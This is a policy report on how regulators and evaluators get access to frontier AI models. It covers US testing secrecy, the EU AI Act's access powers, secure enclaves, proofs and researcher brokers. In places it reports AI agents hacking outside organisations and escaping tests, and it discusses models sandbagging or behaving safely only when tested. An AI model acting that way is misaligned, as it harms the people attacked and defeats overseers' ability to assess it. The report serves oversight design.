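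Federal agencies that have the results don't necessarily influence decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls took it offline, but that its evaluations had little effect. Agencies outside the consultations may know even less. The order lets the lead agencies coordinate with others "as appropriate", which does not entitle a bank regulator or a health agency to see test results before its staff start using the model.

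According to Transformer, the developers' public system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws in confidence, but the public has learned more about American models from British testers than from American ones. ONCD's September request to keep new models from AISI therefore threatened one of the few public sources of government findings about them.

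### Weighing the secrecy

A detailed capability report can help attackers. If it identifies a model, a type of target and the method that worked, a criminal can use it to plan an attack. Before a launch, a foreign intelligence service can also learn from it which company's weights are most worth stealing. These are good reasons to withhold methods and to delay the report until the owners of vulnerable software have repaired it.

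They are weaker reasons to withhold scores. CAISI and AISI published Kimi K3's results four days before the developer was due to release its weights, and reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. If the benefit to defenders justified that report, it is hard to see why a score for an American model should stay secret once the model is on sale with stronger safeguards.

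Developers may also share more if they know that competitors and journalists won't see it. This benefit could be large, because a voluntary system depends on developers' cooperation. But there is no public evidence that developers gave CAISI more after the halt. AISI and METR both received deep access again after publishing unfavourable findings. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the halt, when the centre was still publishing.

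The main drawback of secrecy is that nobody else can check the tester. METR could see the underlying material, so it discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". If the NSA made a similar mistake in a classified test, outsiders could not detect it. The mistake could hurt a developer as easily as the public, since a faulty result might lead officials to restrict a safe model.

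If the government publishes no test results when a developer launches a powerful model, outsiders can't tell whether it found no serious danger, found one and accepted it, or never received the model. A hospital or state regulator would need to take very different precautions in each case. An administration that wants American AI companies to lead the world may prefer this uncertainty to publishing a bad result.

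### Partial remedies

Classified briefings would let Congress check some of the work without publishing it. The five senators had already offered to accept a classified annex to the administration's reply. A briefing would be most useful if the testers gave it and brought their original reports, because a summary from the White House would leave it in control of the evidence. But members could not repeat what they heard, and most state regulators would get nothing.

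Publishing the results after a fixed delay would reach more people. For example, CAISI could release its scores 60 days after a model's launch and leave out the methods. An official who wanted a longer delay would have to give a signed, written reason. The fixed date matters because temporary halts can last longer than intended. CAISI was supposed to pause its reports while agencies implemented the order, and the framework was due by 1 August, but the Associated Press found in November that the centre was still not publishing.

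An inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal department, could look for interference without releasing any test results. The Commerce Department's inspector general could compare CAISSI's first drafts with its final reports and ask who requested each change. However, the White House has no inspector general, so moving CAISSI's senior staff there could put some of the evidence where Commerce's inspector general couldn't get it. Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

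The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House science committee in June, would write CAISI's role into law and authorise $20 million for the centre. According to Transformer, the bill would mostly let the centre continue its existing work with more stability. Unless lawmakers added a duty to publish, CAISI could continue to publish as little as it does now.

The government could start by publishing a list of the models it has tested, with the test dates and the agency responsible. The list would omit scores and methods, so it would help attackers very little. A state regulator could at least use it to check whether a federal tester had examined a model before the state began to use it.

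## European law on who may ask the developer directly

Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents about a general-purpose model and access to the model itself, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Almost everyone else with a role under the Act has to ask the Commission or a national authority to approach the developer on their behalf, so the Act makes these bodies intermediaries.

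Requests about general-purpose models go through the Commission. Most requests about high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring, policing and border control, go through the national market surveillance authorities. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed who may ask for information about high-risk systems. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the amended Act.

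### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 lets the Commission ask a model's developer for the documents the Act requires, and for any further information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. The Commission must state the request's legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the request is sent.

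If the documents don't settle the matter, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk to the Union as a whole. The article mentions access through APIs or other technical means, "including source code", but not weights. In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that access may include the weights, the servers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

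These rules address several weaknesses of voluntary testing through an API. The Commission can specify how many requests the interface must handle, so a developer could not limit officials to a few hundred queries a day. It can make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's access, which keeps the test questions secret. Officials who can see the weights and the servers also have a much better chance of confirming that the model they are testing is the one on sale.

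The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It selects them through an open call or directly from the Act's scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have recently tested models by agreement with developers, so some of the most experienced evaluators will have to explain their ties to developers, though the rule does not automatically exclude them. A developer can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides whether the expert stays.

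### Fines and procedure

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores an information request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

The maximum fine for refusing access is therefore the same as for the offence that access might reveal. A developer with something serious to hide might prefer to pay the fine for refusing. But the Commission can also require it to restrict or withdraw the model, which could cost far more than the fine.

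A case that may end in a fine has four main steps:

1. The Commission opens proceedings. It can use its information and access powers before this point. In an urgent case it can even keep a model off the market first, if the evidence suggests an infringement on its face.
2. It sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.
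3. The developer can ask to see the file. Its outside lawyers and technical experts normally see the documents without redactions, but may not show them to the company.
4. The Commission closes the case or imposes a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

The Commission normally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal request restarts the five-year period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

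The AI Office has some stronger powers over systems than over models. Since the July changes, it alone supervises most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. For these systems, Article 75a lets it inspect premises, order a company to keep data and documents, and impose daily penalties for non-compliance. Articles 91 and 92, which cover models, do not let it order a company to preserve records. This is a serious gap when the evidence is logs from a test several months earlier.

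### Overseers who have to ask the AI Office

The AI Office is a gatekeeper for other overseers who want information about a general-purpose model.

| Who wants the information | What they can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Ask for a Commission request to the developer, under Article 91(3) | A third of the members agree, and the AI Office finds the request necessary and proportionate |
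| National authority investigating a high-risk system | Ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model, under Article 75(3) | It has already made all appropriate efforts to get the information |
| National authority with another enforcement task | Ask the Commission to use its powers, under Article 88(2) | The step is necessary and proportionate |
| Company that builds on the model | Complain about the developer, under Article 89(2) | It gives reasons |

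The panel has 60 independent experts, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, so 20 of them must support a request for information. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. The AI Office has two weeks to decide once it has a complete request, and it can ask for more detail. It must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees and the developer answers, only the member in charge of the task and the contributors may read the answer. That is normally three people in all, so at least 17 of the 20 members who supported the request would not see it.

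The panel can also send the AI Office a formal alert that a model poses a serious risk. This takes a majority, or 31 members if all the seats are filled. The AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to act or close the alert. Limiting who reads trade secrets is reasonable, but letting the AI Office alone decide whether the panel's question deserves an answer is harder to justify, because the panel might want to check something the AI Office has overlooked. The AI Office must, however, report its decisions on such requests to the member states' board, so the board will know about any refusals.

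When a national authority requests information under Article 75(3), the AI Office answers within 30 days. The Office supplies whatever it considers relevant, so the authority may not know what else the developer sent the Office.

### How Article 77 changed

Article 77 covers public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. These bodies need information about high-risk systems because people seldom know why an algorithm rejected them for a job or a benefit. The July amendment changed whom they ask for it.

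| | Original Article 77 | Amended Article 77 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the request | The text does not specify, so a body could write to the provider or the user | The market surveillance authority |
| What that authority does | Learns of the request from the body | Grants access, and asks the provider or user for the material where necessary |
| What a body can get | Documentation | Information or documentation |
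| In what form | Accessible language and format | Accessible language and a machine-readable format, by electronic means |
| How quickly | No time limit | "Without undue delay" |
| The body's other powers | Not mentioned | Explicitly preserved |

In both versions, the body must need the material to carry out its mandate. Under the original wording, the company was the party most likely to dispute that need. Now the market surveillance authority can decide whether the need exists, because it must grant access only if the article's conditions are met.

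No rights body ever used the original version of Article 77, because the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, before the article was due to apply on 2 August. The amended version will have little practical effect for another year, because it covers material that exists under the Act, and providers of high-risk systems don't yet have to produce most of it. The same amendment postponed their duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

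Even then, under Article 111, the rules will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer could keep using an unchanged 2027 hiring tool without its provider ever having to write the documents an equality body would want to read.

### An equality body investigates a hiring system

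Suppose that in 2028 a retailer uses a new system to rank job applicants. Several women who have returned to work after having children complain that they never get an interview. The national equality body wants the system's technical documentation and any results that compare groups of applicants.

Under the original Article 77, the equality body would have written to the software company and told the market surveillance authority it had done so. The company might have replied promptly, argued that the body didn't need the documents, or sent hundreds of pages that a lawyer couldn't follow. The body could then have asked the company a follow-up question directly.

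Under the amended version, the equality body writes to the market surveillance authority. If the authority already has the documents, it can pass them on without involving the company. If not, it asks the company for them and forwards the reply. Follow-up questions also go through the authority. An official there who knows little about discrimination may not notice that the company has sent test results for men and women but none for people with a career break.

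The route gets longer if the software company built its system on someone else's general-purpose model. The equality body may want to know whether the model's developer tested it for bias against mothers. If the market surveillance authority can't find out, it has to ask the AI Office, which may have to ask the developer. The equality body's question could then pass through two public authorities before reaching the developer.

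The documents the equality body receives don't show how the system treats career breaks, so it can make a reasoned request for technical testing under Article 77(3), which still applies. The market surveillance authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and with the equality body's "close involvement". The authority can use its own powers to get the company's training and test data, through an API if necessary. It can get the source code only if tests and documents have not been enough and it needs the code to judge whether the system complies.

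The design of the test could decide the case. Suppose the authority submits two groups of otherwise comparable applications, one with career breaks and one without. The system shortlists 24% of the first group and 30% of the second. If *n* is the number of applications in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.24 × 0.76/*n* + 0.30 × 0.70/*n*)

With 100 applications in each group, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 in each group, it is about 2 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence of a real difference. If the authority chose the smaller test to save money, it could wrongly conclude that the complaint had no basis. The equality body therefore needs a say before the test begins, as well as a copy of the results.

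A draft guidance note from late 2025 interpreted "close involvement" to mean that rights bodies are consulted on the test plan, receive detailed results and have a contact person. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission responded in its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025) that rights bodies should take part at every stage. It also asked for maximum time limits and a fast track for urgent cases, neither of which is in Article 77(3).

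### Is a single contact point a good idea?

A single contact point would be easier for companies. Ireland has nine designated rights bodies, and several of them might ask about the same hiring system. A market surveillance authority can combine their questions, and its staff may understand the technical answers better than the rights bodies would.

The amended route also strengthens enforcement. Under Article 99, a company that gives false or incomplete information to a national competent authority risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its turnover. The Act defines competent authorities to include market surveillance authorities but not equality bodies, so a company that misled an equality body directly would not have faced that fine. It might still have broken other laws.

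The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported a central contact point in *Joint Opinion 1/2026*, but wanted it to leave the powers and independence of data protection authorities intact. They published the opinion while lawmakers were still debating the change.

IHREC was more critical, warning that the Commission's proposal would make the market surveillance authority a "gatekeeper for all access", which could lead to delays, refusals and filtered information. It also doubted that these authorities had the capacity for the extra work. Yet the same letter recommended a single national gateway for notifications and cooperation between the Irish bodies, partly to avoid duplicate requests. IHREC mainly objected to losing the right to bypass the gateway when it didn't work.

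The final text did not restore that right, but it met some of IHREC's other concerns. A rights body must give a "reasoned request" for testing but not for documents. The market surveillance authority must grant access and act without undue delay, though there is no fixed deadline. The article also protects the rights bodies' independence and their powers under other laws. It does not address capacity, which depends on national budgets.

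Data protection authorities will lose little from the change, because EU privacy law already lets them demand information from companies that process personal data. An equality body with its own investigative powers can still write to the retailer under national law. Bodies with few such powers lose the most, because Article 77 would have let them approach the company directly for the first time. Allowing a rights body to approach the company itself after a deadline of, say, 30 days would have kept most of the benefits of a single contact point.

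### Police and migration systems

Article 78(3) sets stricter rules when a police, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider of a high-risk system for biometrics, law enforcement, or migration and border control. The technical documentation stays on that authority's premises. The market surveillance authority can demand immediate access to the documentation or a copy of it, but only those of its staff with the right security clearance may read the documentation or any copy.

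For these systems, each country must assign market surveillance to its data protection authority or a similarly independent body. A data protection authority may therefore have direct access, but an equality body does not. If an equality body wants to know whether a border system treats some nationalities worse than others, a cleared official elsewhere has to read the documents for it. The equality body may at best get a summary, and it can't check what the summary leaves out.

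Some secrecy is justified, because a smuggler could use a description of how a border system selects people for inspection. The rule would be easier to defend if it also let an equality body have one of its own staff cleared. The rule does not apply when the police buy a system from a company that remains the legal provider, so the market surveillance authority can ask that company for the documentation in the usual way.

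### The first requests to developers

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By early September, Virkkunen had confirmed the first information requests, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen said it had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

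In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about that summer's incidents, in which their agents had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Virkkunen did not name the companies publicly. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. It is unclear whether these were the September requests or a second round.

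A formal request makes omissions riskier for the developer. A gap like the one in Anthropic's first search of its transcripts is embarrassing in a voluntary report, but in an answer under Article 91 it could lead to a fine if the Commission found that the company had been negligent.

### Does the Act cover a test before release?

The companies may have a defence in Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers whom Euronews consulted argued that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Act. If they are right, the AI Office could regulate a model's release but not an escape during pre-release testing.

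The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act treats such testing as something a company plans, with a document that sets out its aims, methods, location and duration. Neither company planned to test its agents on outsiders, which weakens the argument that the agents' attacks on real organisations fall outside the exemption.

A better argument is that the exemption ends once a model is on the EU market, so a company testing a model already on sale could not rely on it. An early version of a model that went on sale later would be a harder case. The AI Office needs the companies' records to establish which version ran on which day, and therefore whether the exemption applies. It would make little sense to let a developer use the exemption to withhold those records.

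The AI Office also has a reason to ask about exempt tests. Article 91 covers information the Office needs to judge a developer's compliance, and developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks of what they sell. If a model broke out of a test in July and its developer released it in September, the escape is evidence about the risks of the released model. The exemption may therefore protect a company from a fine for the test but not from questions about it. No court has ruled on this reading.

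The answer will matter to more than two companies. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Other EU laws, including those on hacking, still apply to exempt research, but they don't give the AI Office access to a developer's logs.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

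The AI Office can already demand more documents or evaluate the models under Article 92, so formal proceedings would not give it any new access. There is no public sign that it has tried an evaluation. An evaluation could show what the current models can do, but the AI Office would need the companies' logs to find out what happened in the summer. It has no explicit power to make a model developer preserve those logs, so it has good reason to ask for them soon.

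## Designs that reduce reliance on the gatekeeper

An overseer that can compel a developer to answer still needs to know whether the answer is genuine. Engineers have proposed secure hardware and mathematical proofs for this, and policy researchers have proposed common rules and independent brokers.

### Two sides with secrets

In a model test, the developer wants to hide its weights and the evaluator its questions, because a developer that knows the questions can train the model to pass. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security devices on AI chips, warns that a developer could train a model to hide its abilities on particular test tasks, or behave safely only on those tasks.

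Questions can also leak without intent to cheat. An evaluator that uses an API sends its questions to the developer in plain text, and they may end up in the training data for the next model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to keep logs, but the evaluator can't check that it keeps the promise. An institute that spends months writing 3,000 questions about pathogens can therefore be sure they are secret only until it first uses them.

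The evaluator could keep its questions secret by running the model on its own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights for this reason.

The developer and the evaluator could instead send their secrets to a host they both trust. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private testing, describes a third party that provides the computers for the test. Both sides then depend on the host's honesty and security. A facility that served several developers would also hold their weights in one place, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

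### How a secure enclave works

Confidential computing is meant to make it unnecessary to trust the host. It uses a secure enclave, an isolated environment on a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. In the version that Trask and colleagues describe, a test has six main steps:

1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to sign messages. The maker also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
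2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprints. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed to use. They also check that the attestation contains a random number they have just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old one as new.
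5. The developer sends its weights and the evaluator sends its questions, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. Each side approves the other's code. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Approving the code is difficult because the code that runs a model can contain trade secrets, but code that the evaluator can't read might copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues let the developer black out sensitive passages if a program confirms that those passages use only operations from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers, for example, but nothing that could send data over a network. The evaluator can hide parts of its own method in the same way.

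### The trial with a Google model

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI tested the model on unused questions from MLCommons, an organisation that maintains AI benchmarks. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute separately used its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

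This improved considerably on a 2024 trial by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes the software that coordinated both trials. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the earlier trial used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Both were already public, as *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

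Isaac and colleagues wrote of the new trial that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Trask and colleagues, half of whom work for Google, were more cautious in their technical report. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering work, so the evaluators could not inspect or restrict everything that handled their questions. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not rebuild the exact operating system to check its fingerprint, and a Google service verified the attestation.

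A more basic problem is that Google was both the developer and the cloud provider in this trial. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. The arrangement made an accidental leak much less likely, but it gave weaker protection against a developer determined to read the questions. A later trial could separate these roles by using another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

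Google and its partners published the method but no score, according to MINT Research. The trial also did not show that enclaves save time. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, which need a lot of human coordination, were now a bigger obstacle than computing costs. A developer that started this work only the week before a launch would leave the evaluator little time to test.

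### What attestation leaves to trust

An attestation can prove that a genuine chip loaded particular software. If that software also computes a fingerprint of the weights, the evaluator can confirm that two tests used the same model. But the fingerprint alone doesn't show whether the public uses that model too. A developer could load an unusually cautious version into the enclave, and the signatures would still be valid.

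To close this gap, the developer could run its public service in enclaves as well and let the overseer compare the fingerprints. The overseer would have to check through ordinary accounts, because otherwise the developer could send the overseer's requests to an attested server and everyone else's to a different one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a similar check inside a company, in which an auditor uses an employee's accounts to see whether the model changes over time. The comparison should also include the system prompt and filters, since these affect the answers.

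A mismatch would not prove bad faith, because storing the weights with fewer digits changes the fingerprint completely even if the model behaves almost identically. The overseer could then compare the two versions' answers statistically to judge whether the difference matters.

Users also have to trust the hardware. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, warns in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still considers it a significant extra layer of defence. The chip maker also becomes a new intermediary. It typically decides which programs count as approved, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

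Secret questions don't prevent every kind of manipulation. A model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions. A developer could also submit many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard. An evaluator therefore needs to record every attempt and report how many there were.

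Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cybersecurity tests safer, because an enclave would halt if the model tampered with its software or weights. This seems optimistic, since the system takes the fingerprints when the software loads and would need further checks to detect changes made while the model was running. Blocking the enclave's outgoing connections would do more to prevent an incident like AISI's in July, but would also rule out tests that need the live internet.

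### Looking inside the model

The Google trial gave evaluators the model's answers but not its internal activity. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a way to provide both. Evaluators would work in an enclave through a standard interface, which would give them signals from inside the model but not its raw weights. A controlled exit would limit what they could take out.

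The paper sets out a formal threat model, which specifies the attacks the design must withstand. It analyses the remaining risks and describes three ways to host the system, each dividing trust differently. It concludes that the underlying secure hardware is ready for use, but that engineers still have to build and test the interface.

A controlled exit can limit how much of a model's weights an evaluator takes. A model with 744 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies 744 gigabytes. If the exit lets out one gigabyte per audit, an evaluator can take at most about 0.13% of the weights each time, however well they hide them. But the number of layers in a model or the idea behind a new design fits into a few bytes, so the limit protects the weights much better than the design. Someone also has to inspect what leaves, and if the developer does it, the developer may learn the evaluator's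 questions from the results.

The best published figures on how much enclaves slow a model come from McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves for an experiment by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, so it has an interest in showing that the approach is practical. The experiment used GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA chips. The enclave added 6.7% to the running time in ordinary use and 33.4% when an AISI tool copied the model's internal activity.

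The difference comes from encrypting the traffic between the main processor and the AI chips. Normally, the main processor can start a long recorded sequence of operations with one instruction. With the AISI tool, it has to send each operation individually, so much more traffic passes through the encrypted connection. In one set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds without the tool or the enclave, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone and 2.168 seconds with both. The tool caused about two-thirds of the total slowdown, and McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that better software could reduce the enclave's share.

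Even without that improvement, most overseers could accept the delay, because they would lose little precision in their tests and gain a view of the model's internal activity. If computing time were the only limit, an institute that could run 3,000 queries before a launch could run about 2,250 with the enclave, which adds 33.4% to the computing time. If it found no failures, it could then conclude that the failure rate was below about 1 in 750, instead of 1 in 1,000.

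Model size is a more serious constraint. Trask and colleagues ran their Google model on a single chip, and they expect models with trillions of parameters to need encrypted clusters of machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that developers have put in place.

### Proofs and random checks

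Cryptography can also link an answer to a particular model without relying on a trusted chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, *h*, which is a fingerprint of the weights *W* that reveals nothing useful about them. When the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it knows some *W* for which

hash(*W*) = *h* and model(*W*, *x*) = *y*

The evaluator can check the proof without seeing *W*. A developer that used a different model could not produce a valid proof for that commitment, except with negligible probability.

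In this basic form, the developer still sees the question, so the proof protects only the developer's secrets. Producing the proof also takes far more computation than producing the answer, because the proof has to cover the billions of calculations behind the answer. Proofs are therefore better suited to occasional checks than to a long series of tests. And if the developer supplies proofs only to the evaluator, they don't show which model other customers are using.

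A cheaper method is to check records at random afterwards. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post, proposes devices that record the network traffic of a company's AI hardware. The company keeps the records but gives the overseer a signed fingerprint of each one. The overseer can later pick records at random, and the company must produce the originals for checking in a secure environment. An altered record won't match its fingerprint, and the company can't produce a record it has deleted. If 2% of a developer's answers came from the wrong model, 150 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers.

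This method could be especially useful for logs. With a complete list of fingerprints, an overseer might have noticed the transcripts that Anthropic missed in its first search for hacking incidents. But the list would include only traffic that the devices recorded, so the overseer would also need an independent count of the developer's machines, based for example on electricity use or chip purchases.

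### A common framework for secure access

In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a matrix for negotiating which access is safe enough. The matrix, which followed three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all, rates how much each type of access contributes to each of seven security risks. For model theft, for example, they rate sending queries as a medium risk and reading the model's internals as a high one. They consider the ability to change the internals the most dangerous type of access overall.

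They also list controls for each risk, such as enclaves to protect weights, security screening of evaluators, and logins that expire automatically. An overseer could use the list to turn a vague refusal on security grounds into a discussion of a particular risk. For example, if a developer objected that an old account might remain open after the test, the overseer could propose an automatic expiry date.

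However, the ratings, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, are too broad to settle every dispute. They count fine-tuning as a change to a model's internals, so a developer could cite the high ratings for such changes to refuse it. But retraining a temporary copy on the developer's servers is much safer than changing the public model, and Hurel and colleagues also recommend isolated fine-tuning as a control.

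Their controls also do more to protect the developer's secrets than the evaluator's. They include logging each session and having the developer review patterns in the queries, either of which could reveal the tests. An enclave could protect both parties' secrets if an independent party kept any necessary records. However, Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves mainly to protect weights and prevent accidental exposure, and they make developers responsible for all the technical controls.

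The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. Its next steps are to agree on common definitions of access, set shared security standards and exchange information about incidents. These steps could shorten negotiations with a willing developer, but an unwilling one could adopt the same definitions and still refuse access.

### An independent broker

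A broker could choose which researchers get access, instead of the developer. Harrington and Vermeulen recommended in 2024 that policymakers create an independently mediated access programme for researchers, the only one of their eight recommendations addressed to policymakers rather than industry. Such a programme could stop a developer from favouring friendly researchers, but it would need legal backing to make an unwilling developer take part.

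The EU has already tried a similar system for large online platforms and search engines. Article 40(4) of its Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers obtain non-public data to study risks to society. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that researchers can apply through the national regulator in their own country, called a Digital Services Coordinator, or directly to the coordinator in the country where the platform is based. The platform's coordinator makes the final decision and sends the platform a formal request. TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* confirms that the company accepts no direct applications for this data.

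Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, is responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what's next*. Its decisions therefore largely determine how well the system works.

| Date | Progress of the DSA route |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | In an Irish survey, 103 researchers planned to make 602 requests in the first year |
| 28 October 2025 | The application portal opened |
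| 19 February 2026 | One team received a rejection after about 80 working days |
| 19 May 2026 | Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications |
| 16 September 2026 | Coordinators had approved none |

The May figure comes from the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). It is only about 8% of the number of requests in the Irish survey, although more than half of the first year had passed. People often apply less than they say they will, so demand may be lower than the survey suggested. The paperwork may also have discouraged researchers. They need a data management plan, an assessment of privacy risks and strong security, and they have to apply separately for each platform.

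The team rejected in February had applied on the day the portal opened. According to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), the application failed five of seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers or were independent enough from commercial interests. Two members had previously taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so unfamiliarity with the system is not an obvious explanation. The rejection shows that experienced applicants can struggle to meet the conditions, though a single case can't establish whether the coordinator was too strict.

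The September figure comes from *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which is Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Bruns calls the coordinators "a major gatekeeper". Ten and a half months without an approval is a poor start, even though the coordinators have good reason to be careful with data that could reveal people's private lives and any new system takes time to settle.

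Platforms decide on requests for public data, under a different part of Article 40. Bruns reports that X has rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters. The comparison with the coordinators is imperfect because public data is less sensitive, but it shows why researchers might want an independent broker and why independence alone doesn't guarantee better access.

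A broker this slow would be little use before a model's release. Evaluators would wait eighty working days before any testing began, which is four times the period that the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. A broker for AI models could save time by approving evaluators in advance and then deciding only whether each test fell within their approval. It should also have a short deadline and a separate body to hear appeals.

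The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, and OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to meet the additional obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers could then ask for non-public data about how people use ChatGPT, a kind of data developers have rarely shared. But the designation covers the service, so it does not give researchers a general right to examine OpenAI's weights or unreleased models.

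### Who still has to agree

Each design helps with some stages of an access request and leaves others to the gatekeeper.

| Design | Stages it can improve | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Delivery, verification | The developer has to agree to the test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Verification | The developer still sees the questions |
| Signed records with random checks | Verification | The system misses unrecorded machines |
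| Shared secure facility | Delivery | Both sides have to trust the host |
| RUSI's framework | Scope, delivery | It creates no right of access |
| Independent broker with legal powers | Permission, scope | The broker can delay or refuse |

None of these designs guarantees disclosure. An evaluator could use a signed result from an enclave to prove that a score was genuine, but its contract might still forbid it to publish the score. In the system that Trask and colleagues describe, the two sides can agree that only one of them will receive the result.

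The enclave also gives the developer a veto over every test, because code runs only after both sides approve it. Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off as well. An evaluator could at least ask the developer to record its reasons for each veto, and publish how many tests it had blocked.

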